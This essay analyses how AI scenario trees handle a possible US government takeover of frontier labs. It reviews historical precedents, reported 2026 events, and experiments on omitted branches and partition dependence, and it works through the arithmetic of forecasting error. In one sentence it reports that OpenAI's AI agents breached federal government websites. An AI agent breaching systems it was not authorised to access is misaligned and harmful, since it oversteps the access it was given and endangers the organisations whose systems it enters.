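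Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a way for the government to acquire large stakes in certain companies without buying them. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes a one-time tax of 50 percent, paid in stock to a public fund that would have voting rights and board seats. The government doesn't normally compensate people for taxes. The companies would surely argue that this tax is really a taking, which requires compensation, and it is hard to guess how the courts would rule.

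### Railways, rescues and Intel

American governments have taken control of private companies before, usually in wartime or a financial crisis.

| Case | Did the government run the company? | Did it own a majority? | Had Congress agreed? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1917 | Yes | No | Yes, in a 1916 law | The owners got them back in March 1920 |
| Steel mills, 1952 | In name only | No | No | The Supreme Court ended it after 55 days |
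| General Motors, 2009 | Partly | Yes, about 61 percent | It had created the rescue fund, for financial firms | The government sold its last shares in 2013, at a loss |
| Intel, 2025 | No | No | Critics say not | The government still holds the shares |

The railways are the clearest example of control without ownership. Woodrow Wilson announced their takeover in December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War. The government ran the trains as one system and guaranteed the owners an annual payment based on their earlier income. A wartime takeover of AI labs could follow the same pattern, but a lab that had spent two years on secret military work might have no customers left when its owners got it back. The railways were worth about as much when they were returned as when they were taken.

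In the rescues of 2008 and 2009, the government took nearly 80 percent of the insurer AIG and a majority of General Motors. It also asked General Motors' chief executive to resign. These companies were close to failure, so their owners had little choice. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a far better position to refuse. That could change if investment in AI collapsed before the labs became profitable, and a bailout might then give the government a controlling stake. This kind of takeover would follow from investors' disappointment with AI, so it could happen even if AI progress were slow. The British government's five scenarios, in which state control rises with AI capability, do not include this possibility.

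Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, sees recent federal stakes in companies, including Intel, as bids for control instead of rescues, and complains that there is no plan to sell them. The government has no representative on Intel's board, which weakens her case, but she has better examples. According to the Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*, which draws on Reuters, the commerce secretary sought 51 percent of Pure Lithium in July. The company offered 9.9 percent and the deal collapsed. Officials were willing to seek control of a private technology company in peacetime, but the startup was able to refuse.

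These cases don't produce a usable base rate (the frequency of similar past events), partly because it is unclear what to count. Counting companies that the government fully ran would include the railways and exclude Intel, while counting those it majority-owned would include General Motors and exclude the railways. Presidents also seized dozens of plants during the Second World War, many of them over strikes, and including these would concentrate most of the count in a few years.

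Choosing the period to divide by is just as hard. One takeover of the railways in about 110 years is a rate of less than 1 percent a year. Counting only the 19 months when the United States was fighting in the First World War raises the rate to more than 60 percent a year. Neither figure is a sensible estimate for AI labs in 2029, because the likelihood of a takeover depends on whether that year resembles wartime.

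Congress has since removed the requisition power that existed in 1950, which makes a takeover less likely than the older record suggests. But the government has bought stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, which CBS News calls unprecedented, and a president used to the government owning shares may find a larger stake less shocking. Nuclear weapons, the most common comparison for AI, began as a government project, so there was no private industry to take over.

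### Gradual control or a single project

People who expect the government to gain control gradually think a complete takeover would be difficult and mostly unnecessary. The frontier labs have taken more than a trillion dollars of private money, and some are parts of Google and Meta, which have built their other products around the same models. Removing the labs would damage companies that many Americans own shares in. Many policymakers also believe the United States leads in AI because of private competition, and would be reluctant to replace that competition with a government department.

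The case for soft nationalisation is that officials can meet many of their security aims without taking over the labs. They can require better protection against spies, put permanent inspectors inside the labs, demand approval for large training runs, screen customers, or insist on a seat on the board. The government would add such powers one at a time as new worries arose and would turn to full nationalisation only as a last resort. Each step is also cheaper and easier to defend in court than a seizure.

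In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks it unlikely that most democracies will seize their labs, but says nationalisation has already begun if it includes equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts. This definition is hard to use in a forecast because it would cover nearly every country with an AI industry, including ones whose officials have no say over what a lab trains.

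The opposing argument is that national security will force the state to do more. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, a US policy institute, that private companies may need government help to stop determined states from stealing their models. She also notes that in 2024 a commission appointed by Congress to study China urged a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts a government project for similar reasons.

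Neither piece of evidence implies a takeover, because Barnett and Scher's milder arrangement would deal with spies without a government project, and the government could pay for a race to AGI through contracts. The national security case for a takeover is strongest where these methods are too slow. If an AI system designed a new weapon, or a foreign power was about to steal a model that could, a president might have only days to act, while negotiating a contract or passing a licensing law takes months.

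The government could also take over the labs gradually, without anyone having chosen a takeover. Suppose it gains a veto over releases in 2027, a power to approve training runs in 2029 and a say in who runs each lab in 2031. Each measure is milder than nationalisation, but together they would bring the government close to controlling the labs. An author who expected this would draw several small decision nodes spread over years instead of one large one, and the president in AI 2040 would find some of those decisions already made.

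### What happened in 2026

The closest thing to an attempted takeover came in late February, during a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly warned that he could use the DPA to make the company provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms. A Fortune article quoted on SoylentNews said this would have been "a sort of soft nationalization of Anthropic's production pipeline". Officials were reportedly still discussing the DPA in April, after Anthropic announced a model that could carry out advanced cyberattacks. The threat shows that a senior official was willing to consider compulsion over an ordinary commercial dispute, not only in a war. The government never had to defend an order in court, so we don't know whether compulsion would have worked.

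In June the debate turned to ownership, when Sanders published his plan for 50 percent stakes and Trump said the two of them were not far apart on economics. Dolan writes in *Automatic for the people?* that officials had held early talks with AI companies about giving the government shares. In July OpenAI reportedly offered 5 percent. That stake would be worth $70 billion at the valuation OpenAI was seeking by the autumn, nearly eight times what the government invested in Intel.

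A stake of that kind could make some takeovers less likely. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest in helping the companies grow. If the government held 5 percent of OpenAI on the public's behalf, shutting down the company's research would reduce the value of that stake. The Sanders plan would give the government much more control through votes and board seats, but its fund would also pay dividends to citizens, who might resent a president for ending the payments.

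Trump told TIME on 28 September that he would not nationalise the frontier labs. When asked why the government didn't take shares in them, he said "I might", according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). His general view in the transcript published by TIME (2026) is that regulation can put companies out of business and that America is winning and should keep winning.

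This is the most direct evidence about the current president's intentions, and it counts against nationalisation before his term ends in January 2029. It shouldn't count for too much, because Trump ruled out federal regulation of AI in the autumn and then told CBS in November that he didn't "mind guardrails", as The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports. The question he answered was also about nationalisation, and he could reject that while still wanting control by other means.

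The day after the interview, Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on the companies' models. Signing was voluntary, and the accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. It is weaker than the mildest form in the table of government controls, because a company that ignores it doesn't lose a contract.

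The accord followed reports that OpenAI's AI agents had breached federal government websites. This resembles the kind of alarming event that is supposed to push a government into taking control, but Trump responded by warning of penalties and letting the companies police themselves. Someone who expects a takeover could reply that nobody died and that a worse incident would bring a stronger response. That may be right, but it means a takeover would require something more serious than a breach of government websites.

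On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is a task force that coordinates policy, and Trump's announcement gave it no stated authority over the companies. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it has 120 days to recommend a role for the federal government, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027. Clayton has said it will look at existing law and what Congress might do. Its four leaders include an intelligence chief and a senior Pentagon official, so it could recommend tighter security controls, but it could equally recommend very little.

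The latest events concern Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI labs use. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November and reinstated him less than two weeks later, allegedly after intense lobbying by the White House. The government owned no shares in Nvidia and had issued no order. If the allegation is true, informal pressure helped decide who runs one of the world's most valuable companies, and none of the six forms covers that kind of influence.

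Trump then said he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia as well. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that White House officials wanted people to take the idea seriously, but that Trump had not raised it with the company and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued against it. Trump was talking about a deal like Intel's, which wouldn't let the government influence who got chips. A controlling stake would, and that would affect every American lab without changing who owned them.

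### Opinions without odds

Most people who have spoken publicly about nationalisation have not given probabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March that nationalisation "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", as quoted in Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. He added that it might be better if building AGI were a government project. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, said in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs, according to Fortune (2026). Hastings-Woodhouse says that experts disagree about the chance of a centralised project and takes no position herself.

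These remarks can't be turned into a forecast. Altman could mean 5 percent or 30 percent, and he gave no date. Both men also have an interest in the answer, since Altman runs a company that might be taken over and Karp was urging other executives to change their behaviour before it was too late.

A forecasting question would have to define both the event and the date precisely. "Will the United States nationalise an AI lab by 2030?" might resolve as yes after the government takes a 5 percent stake under one set of rules, and as no after a complete wartime takeover under another, because the owners would still hold their shares. A better question would be whether, by a given date, a federal official can lawfully order one of the three largest American labs to start, stop or release a particular model against its board's wishes. The rules would also need to specify whether an order counts while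 a court has suspended it. A probability published without such terms can't be safely used in a scenario tree.

### What the evidence supports for each form

The evidence differs so much between the forms that a single branch called "takeover" would hide most of it.

| Form | Evidence by December 2026 | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement conditions | The Pentagon already buys from the labs and has fought with one over terms | Part of the trunk |
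| Licensing and export controls | Chip exports need licences; Trump resists broad AI regulation but says he accepts guardrails | Export controls in the trunk, licences for training or release as a branch |
| Compelled priority under the DPA | One reported threat, and a recent use of the Act to subsidise fuel | A branch, with a further split on whether the courts allow it |
| Equity stake | The Intel precedent, OpenAI's reported offer, and interest from both Trump and Sanders | A strong branch for small stakes, a weaker one for stakes with control |
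| Single centralised project | A recommendation from a commission appointed by Congress, but no sign of one being set up | A branch that probably needs a crisis or a new president |
| Full ownership | The president has said no, and buying OpenAI alone could cost $1.4 trillion | A small branch, most believable after a financial collapse or with a new law |

An export control rule from January 2026 requires Nvidia and other sellers to give the US government a share of the proceeds from some chip sales to China, according to Mint. A scenario that starts in 2027 with no government involvement in AI would therefore already be out of date.

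Of the six forms, small equity stakes have most clearly become more likely, but a small stake without votes is not a takeover. Adding up the evidence for all six forms would therefore overstate the probability of a takeover, because much of that evidence is for shareholding without control.

The president who chooses a plan in AI 2040 is also Trump's successor, so Trump's refusal to nationalise the labs is only weak evidence about that choice. Support for public ownership already comes from more than one source. Sanders wants the public to own half of each company, and on the left *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for full public ownership. The R Street Institute opposes government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A candidate who promised in 2028 to take over the labs would be joining a debate already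 two years old.

Such a candidate could probably gain considerable control over the labs through licences, contracts and the DPA without Congress. Full ownership or a lasting centralised project would be much harder without a new law, so the tree also needs a node for whether the president's party controls Congress.

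## What do experiments show about judging from an incomplete tree?

People who judge from a tree with missing branches give too little probability to whatever is missing, even when the tree has an explicit branch for "all other problems". Psychologists have found this among college students and professionals. They have also found that an outcome tends to look more likely once somebody splits it into named parts. An author who adds a takeover branch to correct an omission can therefore overcorrect.

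### The car that won't start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The complete tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus one for all other problems. Each person estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch, and the answers had to add up to 100. The instructions included a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

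*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports results for three groups of students. A group of 93 saw the complete tree, a group of 29 saw a tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, and a group of 26 saw a tree without the battery, fuel system and engine branches.

In the complete tree, "all other problems" got 7.8 percent, while the starting system, ignition and mischief got 39 percent in total. On the short tree without those three, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8 percent, but the students gave it 14 percent. On the other short tree, it should have been 61.1 percent, but they gave it 22.7 percent.

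People shown the tree without ignition answered almost exactly as one would expect if the removed causes did not exist. The third column below shows the complete tree's figures for the remaining branches, scaled up to total 100.

| Branch | Complete tree (%) | Scaled up, ignoring the removed causes (%) | Students' answers to the short tree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 31.6 | 30.9 |
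| Engine | 7.6 | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Starting, ignition and mischief | 39.0 | – | – |

A forecaster who leaves out a "something else" branch and scales up the listed branches makes the same error. The students made it even though their tree had such a branch, so including one doesn't solve the problem if people assign too little to it. Their estimates fit this pattern less closely on the other short tree, where scaling up would give "all other problems" 16.7 percent and the students gave it 22.7 percent.

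A second study repeated the finding. It also found that people who saw a short tree gave a lower overall probability of a starting failure than people who saw the complete tree. The missing branches therefore affected their estimate of the total as well as how they divided it into parts.

The researchers then gave the task to professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the complete tree and 16 saw the one without ignition. The mechanics put "all other problems" at 6 percent with the complete tree and 21.5 percent with the shorter one, where the consistent figure would have been 44.1. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That is a little harsh, since the mechanics got about halfway to the consistent figure and the students got less than a third of the way on the same short tree. But the groups were so small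 that this difference is uncertain.

Engineers also overlook causes in their own analyses, where nobody has removed a branch. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the cables controlling several safety systems ran so close together that one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems.

### Why the missing causes lose their share

Slovic and colleagues explain the result by availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A student who sees no branch for the ignition doesn't think of the ignition, so it adds nothing to the estimate for "all other problems". This fits the figures in the table and the mechanics' better performance, because mechanics have more causes in memory.

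The students may also have taken the list as evidence of which causes were most likely. The instructions called the named branches "major deficiencies", which suggests that somebody who knew about cars had picked out the main causes. A student who knew little about engines could then sensibly give a low figure for everything else. This explanation works less well for the mechanics, who had their own knowledge to rely on and still gave "all other problems" less than half of what it should have had. Researchers could test the explanation directly by telling some participants that the branches had been drawn at random. If those participants still gave a low figure, trust in the list could not be the reason.

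Trusting the list is riskier with AI scenarios, because authors also leave out futures they don't consider unlikely, as the Centre for Future Generations did.

Some people may also have stretched the remaining categories. A bad cable between the battery and the starter motor could go under "battery" if the tree has no branch for the starting system. Someone who put it there would not have forgotten the cause. Similarly, a reader of a scenario with no takeover branch might count a takeover under regulation, as a strict form of it.

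Fox and Clemen (2005) offer a further explanation in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. They report that probability estimates lean towards a uniform distribution over whatever events the analyst lists, and suggest that people start with equal probabilities and then adjust them too little for what they know. The effect is called partition dependence because the estimates depend on how the analyst partitions, or divides, the possibilities.

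*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such a judgement as a weighted combination of a person's support for the event and a prior belief that all the listed events are equally likely. In simple form, with n branches, b for the probability a person would give on the evidence alone, and w for the weight on equal shares:

estimate = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × b

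Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a 10 percent chance of a government takeover of the labs by 2035, and w, the weight on an equal split across the branches, is 0.3. A yes-or-no question has two branches, so the estimate is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22 percent. If the question instead lists four branches (no control, control through contracts, licensing, and takeover), an equal share is 25 percent and the estimate falls to 14.5 percent, even though the evidence is the same.

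Equal shares alone cannot explain the car results. With four branches, an equal share is 25 percent, while the consistent figures for "all other problems" ranged from 44.1 to 61.1 percent. Anyone who mixed the two would answer between 25 percent and the consistent figure. All three groups who saw a short tree answered below 25 percent, so they must also have forgotten, discounted or moved some of the missing causes, unless they did not count "all other problems" as a full branch.

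### How well partition dependence replicates

The best recent test is *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025), which repeated several experiments that Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich published in 2003. It had 603 American participants, while the originals had between 42 and 144 students. Each person answered one of two versions of the same question. One asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't. The other asked for the probability that the hottest day next week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, one for each day.

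The table gives the median answers from Ding and Feldman's draft.

| Question | Equal share: yes-or-no wording / full-list wording (%) | Median, yes-or-no wording (%) | Median, full-list wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, one possibility in seven | 50 / 14 | 23.75 | 15 |
| Sports, one possibility in seven | 50 / 14 | 20 | 15 |
| Best-performing stock, one in 30 | 50 / 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Job candidate, one in ten | 50 / 10 | 70 | 50 |
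| Weather, five possibilities in seven | 50 / 71 | 60 | 71 |

In the last row, which is the most informative, the wording that brings the whole list to mind raised the estimate, as predicted. This counts against the simpler explanation that one wording just makes people cautious.

The difference on the stock question was too small to be reliable, and the two statistical tests gave conflicting results on the sports question. Ding and Feldman call the replication "mostly successful", with weaker effects than the original. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online record of replications, rates the outcome "mixed". Both descriptions are fair. The effect seems to be real, but a scenario author shouldn't expect every change of wording to shift readers' judgments by 20 points.

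The two experimenters also tested a choice. People could take 10 dollars for certain, or 50 dollars if IBM turned out to be the day's best performer in the Dow Jones index. In 2003, 23 percent had taken the gamble under the yes-or-no wording and 11 percent under the other. In the replication the figures were 21 and 24 percent, so the effect was gone. The choice concerned a stock, and wording had not reliably changed people's estimates on the stock question either, so the result doesn't show that wording affects estimates but not decisions.

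Other work does find the effect in decisions. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that the way options were grouped changed how people divided money among beneficiaries and what they chose from a menu. The effect was weaker among people with more relevant experience. One team failed to reproduce the paper's result on choosing sweets from bowls, and another succeeded. If the finding holds for policy, a foundation that divides its budget among the plans in a scenario would tend to give each listed plan something, and an unlisted plan would start with no share.

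According to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people still show partition dependence when they give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. Ranges also tend to be too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people set limits meant to contain the true value 98 percent of the time, the true value fell outside them in 20 to 50 percent of cases.

### Support theory

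Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) accounts for missing branches and added branches with one idea. People judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally convincing. The support for a description, written s, is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true and its alternative B is not is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

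A general description usually has less support than the same event spelled out in parts. Psychologists call spelling it out "unpacking".

Let A be "the government takes over an AI lab by 2035", with an invented support of 1, and let B be "it does not", with an invented support of 4. The judged probability of a takeover is 1/5, or 20 percent. Unpacking A or B into more specific possibilities changes this probability, even though the event stays the same. If someone unpacks A into a takeover by emergency order, through a bailout, or as part of a national project, the three parts remind people of reasons they had overlooked. If this raises A's support to 2, the probability becomes 2/6, or 33 percent. If the person instead unpacks B into the various ways the labs could stay private, and B's support rises to 6, the probability falls to 1/7, or 14 percent.

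*Support Theory* reports experiments confirming that when there are only two possibilities, the probabilities people assign to them add up to 1. When there are more than two, the probabilities people assign to the parts tend to add up to more than the probability they assign to the whole, which psychologists call subadditivity.

Removing a branch is the reverse of unpacking, so we can use the formula to measure how much support the missing causes lose. If the complete tree's percentages stand for support, the battery, fuel and engine branches have a combined support of 53.3. On the short tree, those three branches got 85.7 percent and "all other problems" got 14 percent, which implies a support of 53.3 × 14/85.7, or 8.7, for everything else. On the complete tree, the same causes had a support of 46.8, so they kept about 19 percent of their support when their branches were removed. The same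 calculation gives 19 percent for the other short tree and 35 percent for the mechanics. The exact match between the two student groups is probably partly luck, because the groups were so small.

The car experiment may understate the problem for AI scenarios. Tversky and Koehler found that subadditivity is stronger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies, and the car task asked for frequencies, as failures out of every 100. A scenario branch such as a president taking over the labs in 2029 is a one-time event, so readers have no past cases to count and must judge its probability.

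### When adding branches inflates an outcome

The experiment shows that the two groups of students were inconsistent, but it doesn't show that those who saw the complete car tree were right. The researchers compared the groups' answers with each other and had no record of why real cars fail to start. If naming a cause raises its estimate, students who saw the complete tree may have given too much to its six named causes, and the correct figure for "all other problems" on the short tree may be below 46.8 percent. The true figures could lie between the two groups' answers or outside them.

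In the same paper, Fischhoff and colleagues found that people considered a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches. Extra detail under the existing branches had only a small effect. An author can therefore make an outcome seem more important by drawing it as two branches, without adding any information.

Partition dependence also predicts this. In the example with four forms of government control, the forecaster gave a takeover a probability of 14.5 percent. Splitting the takeover branch into emergency orders, a national project and majority ownership makes six branches, three of which are takeovers. Their equal shares total half, so the estimate rises to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22 percent. An author who separates the forms of control should therefore first estimate the probability of any takeover and then divide that probability among the forms.

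In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists and others worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. The outcomes excluded one another and covered every possibility, so the probabilities participants assigned to them should have added up to 1, but after the exercises they added up to more.

Tetlock sorts experts into "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things through one big idea. Foxes were generally better forecasters, but the scenario exercises inflated their totals more because they could see how almost any story might come true. Being open-minded therefore doesn't protect against this error and may make it worse.

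In the car task, the answers had to add up to 100, so raising the probability of one branch meant lowering that of others. Tetlock's experts judged each future separately, so they could raise one probability without lowering another. Readers of AI scenarios can do the same. After a vivid chapter on a national AI project, they may consider such a project more likely without considering anything else less likely.

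Scaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 only partly corrects the error. Suppose three futures get probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. Dividing each by 1.2 gives about 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. If a good story had inflated the first from 0.3 and the other two were sound, the first is still too high and the other two are now too low. The organisers of a later forecasting tournament tried to prevent the error with training that taught forecasters to imagine more futures and use decision trees, and warned them against probabilities that add up to more than 1.

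Vividness probably contributes to the inflation. Slovic and colleagues report that people judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many. People's estimates for different causes of death also had a correlation of about 0.7 with newspaper coverage, although this alone doesn't prove that the newspapers caused the errors. The same chapter describes how biologists in the 1970s raised the remote risks of genetically engineered organisms and soon regretted it. People at first praised them for being responsible, but as the debate went on, many forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. A scenario group that published a dramatic takeover branch could have a similar experience.

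Naming parts of an event can also lower its estimated probability if the parts are unusual examples, as Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004. People gave a lower probability to a death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to a death from disease. The likely reason is that "disease" makes people think of typical fatal diseases, such as heart disease and cancer, and the list draws attention away from them. This result conflicts with the 1994 version of support theory, in which spelling out an event can never reduce its support.

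So the choice of examples matters as much as their number. If an author's only example of a takeover is soldiers occupying a data centre, readers may think a takeover less likely than if the author had mentioned one without giving an example. A duller example, such as a law giving a federal agency the final say over training and release, would probably make a takeover seem more likely.

### From car trees to AI stories

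Readers of AI scenarios probably also overlook what is missing. Students knew roughly how cars work and had a line on the page for everything else, yet they still overlooked the ignition. Someone reading about an American president's options in 2029 has less relevant experience and usually no such line. Expertise should help, but the mechanics' results suggest that it helps only partly. One reader did notice that AI 2040 had no takeover branch, but that doesn't show how many others missed it.

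The car experiments are a poor guide to judging from a tree that omits a whole axis, such as who controls the labs. When Fischhoff and colleagues removed the ignition branch, its probability clearly belonged under "all other problems", but a residual branch can't make up for a missing axis. Partition dependence doesn't help either, because it describes how people divide probability among listed outcomes, and the list doesn't include the missing axis.

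Extra detail had little effect in the car tree, but it was only a few more lines in a diagram. AI 2040, by contrast, follows Plan A year by year and only sketches plans such as B and S. Tetlock's exercises are closer to this because his experts worked through stories. Those exercises suggest that a detailed plan may seem more likely than a sketched one, but they don't show whether it also seems wiser, which matters more for a recommendation.

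None of these experiments gave people a long story with one main path and asked about a branch the story left out. An experiment could do this by randomly assigning readers to one of four versions of a scenario. The first would leave out any takeover, the second would mention the possibility in a sentence, the third would follow a takeover for several pages, and the fourth would follow an unrelated branch for the same number of pages. All readers would then estimate the chance of a precisely defined takeover by 2035.

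If one sentence raised the estimate nearly as much as several pages, the main problem would be that readers hadn't thought of a takeover. A much larger rise after the full story would suggest that its vividness affected the estimate. The unrelated branch would show whether any long addition has the same effect. To study the missing axis, the researchers could also ask readers how well Plan A would work if the government ran the labs, and see whether those given the version without a takeover had any answer.

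Such a study would have the same weakness as the car experiment, because nobody knows the right answer for 2035. The researchers could add questions that resolve within a year, such as whether the government will acquire voting shares in a particular lab, and then check which group's estimates were more accurate.

### Language models as judges

Authors may also ask a language model to judge which branches are likely, but there is some reason for caution. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), models asked for a single probability tend to give extreme answers, and earlier research found that their stated confidence mostly fell between 80 and 100 percent. The paper also cites findings that asking for several candidate answers at once, each with a probability, can make some models' confidence match their accuracy better on some sets of questions.

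That task differs from judging someone else's tree because the model writes its own list of candidates. It can therefore leave out the same branch the author did, and better calibration on the listed answers wouldn't reveal the omission.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models what percentages they attach to words such as "likely" and "unlikely", and measured how far the percentages for each pair of opposites were from adding up to 100. It relates these gaps to research on unpacking but says the mechanism is different, so its results can't replace a test with missing branches. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) examines whether a decision model's probabilities obey the axioms of probability, which is useful because a model can violate them even if its answers are well calibrated on average.

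The car experiment would be easy to repeat with a language model. A researcher could give the model the complete tree in one conversation and a shortened tree in another, then check whether it adds the omitted branches' probability to "all other problems". The model may have seen the published study during training, so a new tree about control of the AI labs would be a better test than the car tree. The researcher could then split one branch of the new tree in two to see whether the total probability the model gives that outcome rises.

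## How does an omitted branch change a forecast or a plan?

An omitted branch distorts a forecast even if the forecaster judges every other branch correctly. The error grows with the probability of the missing branch and with the difference between its outcome and the average of the others. A choice between plans is less sensitive, because it changes only if a different plan does better in the missing branch by enough to outweigh its disadvantage in the others.

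### The error in a forecast

Let q be the true probability of the omitted branch. The remaining branches add up to 1 − q, so a forecaster who makes them add up to 1 has to divide each of them by 1 − q:

reported probability = true probability / (1 − q)

Omitting a branch with a probability of 0.2 makes every listed branch look 25 percent more likely than it is, and omitting one with a probability of 0.5 makes every listed branch look twice as likely.

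The omission also changes any expected value, which is the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Let A be the average over the included branches and V the value on the omitted one. The tree reports A, but the true average is (1 − q) × A + q × V, so:

error = A − [(1 − q) × A + q × V] = q × (A − V)

The following example concerns the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2040, and all its numbers are invented. To keep the branches from overlapping, the last three assume that the labs stay private.

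| Branch | True probability | Probability if the tree omits takeover | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government takeover | 0.20 | – | 0.60 or 0.20 |
| Deal with China | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Private race | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Shutdown | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Without the takeover branch, the tree gives a risk of 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.305. If a takeover has a probability of 0.20 and carries a risk of 0.60, the true risk is 0.8 × 0.305 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.364, so the tree's estimate is too low. If a takeover instead carries a risk of 0.20, the true risk is 0.284, so the estimate is too high.

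We can't tell from a missing takeover branch whether a scenario is too pessimistic or too optimistic. Both values for the takeover risk are defensible, because much depends on how the government would run the labs. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a centralised project could damage national security if it is not designed and executed cautiously and securely enough. A forecaster with no opinion on this can still conclude that the true total lies between 0.244 and 0.444, because the takeover risk must lie between 0 and 1.

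If the takeover risk were 0.305, the omission would cause no error in the total, but the tree would still give other wrong probabilities. For example, the probability that private companies keep control of the labs would be 1 instead of 0.8.

The figure of 0.305 is correct for the risk if no takeover happens. The relative odds of the listed branches are also correct, since a private race is 3.5 times as likely as a deal in both columns. The forecast is wrong because it omits the no-takeover condition, and adding "if the labs stay private" would correct it.

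All this assumes that the missing probability spreads evenly over the other branches. A reader may instead count a takeover as part of whichever branch resembles it most. If all 0.20 goes to the private race, because a national project would also race China, the reported risk is 0.324. If it goes to the deal, the reported risk is 0.264. Adding a residual "something else" branch with a probability of 0.20 would correct the probabilities, but someone would still have to estimate the risk in that branch.

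A missing branch also prevents a forecaster from learning from events. Suppose government officials move into the labs' offices, and this is ten times as likely if a takeover is coming as if it isn't. In the full tree, the probability of a takeover rises from 0.20 to about 0.71. In the short tree, it starts at zero and stays there, so the forecaster has to interpret the news as a sign of a deal, a race or a shutdown.

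### When a different plan wins

Suppose legislators are choosing between two sets of rules for advanced AI. The first applies only to private firms. It scores 10 if the labs stay private and 0 if the government takes them over, because there would be no private labs left to regulate. The second applies to whoever controls the models, including a federal agency. It scores 8 in both cases rather than 10, because rules written for everyone fit companies less closely. These scores are also invented.

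The first set has an expected score of 10 × (1 − q), and the second always has 8.

| Probability of takeover (q) | Rules for private firms only | Rules for whoever controls the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.20 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.30 | 7 | 8 |

Omitting the takeover branch from a tree sets q, the probability of a takeover, to zero, which makes the rules for private firms look like the better choice. The second set of rules is better if q exceeds 0.20.

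More generally, let L be the winning plan's lead on the included branches and S the amount by which it falls behind on the omitted one. The other plan wins if:

q > L / (L + S)

Here L is 2 and S is 8, which gives 0.20. If the plan that leads on the included branches also leads on the omitted one, no value of q reverses the choice. Omitting a branch that hurts both plans equally can therefore make a forecast badly wrong without changing the decision.

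The threshold depends on what a takeover would involve. Replying to a reader's comment on *Soft Nationalization*, one of its authors argues that the US government may want only certain kinds of control. It could have a large say over cybersecurity, weapons development and keeping technology from China, while owning little or none of the labs and having less control over commercial uses. The rules for private firms would then still cover a good deal and might score 4 instead of 0, which would raise the threshold to about 0.33. The rules for everyone might also do worse than expected, because a president who ran the labs could try to exempt them from the rules. If the rules for everyone scored only 5 after a takeover, and the rules for private firms still scored 0, the threshold would be about 0.29.

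A planner therefore only needs to know whether the probability of takeover is above or below the threshold. The evidence can't support a precise estimate anyway.

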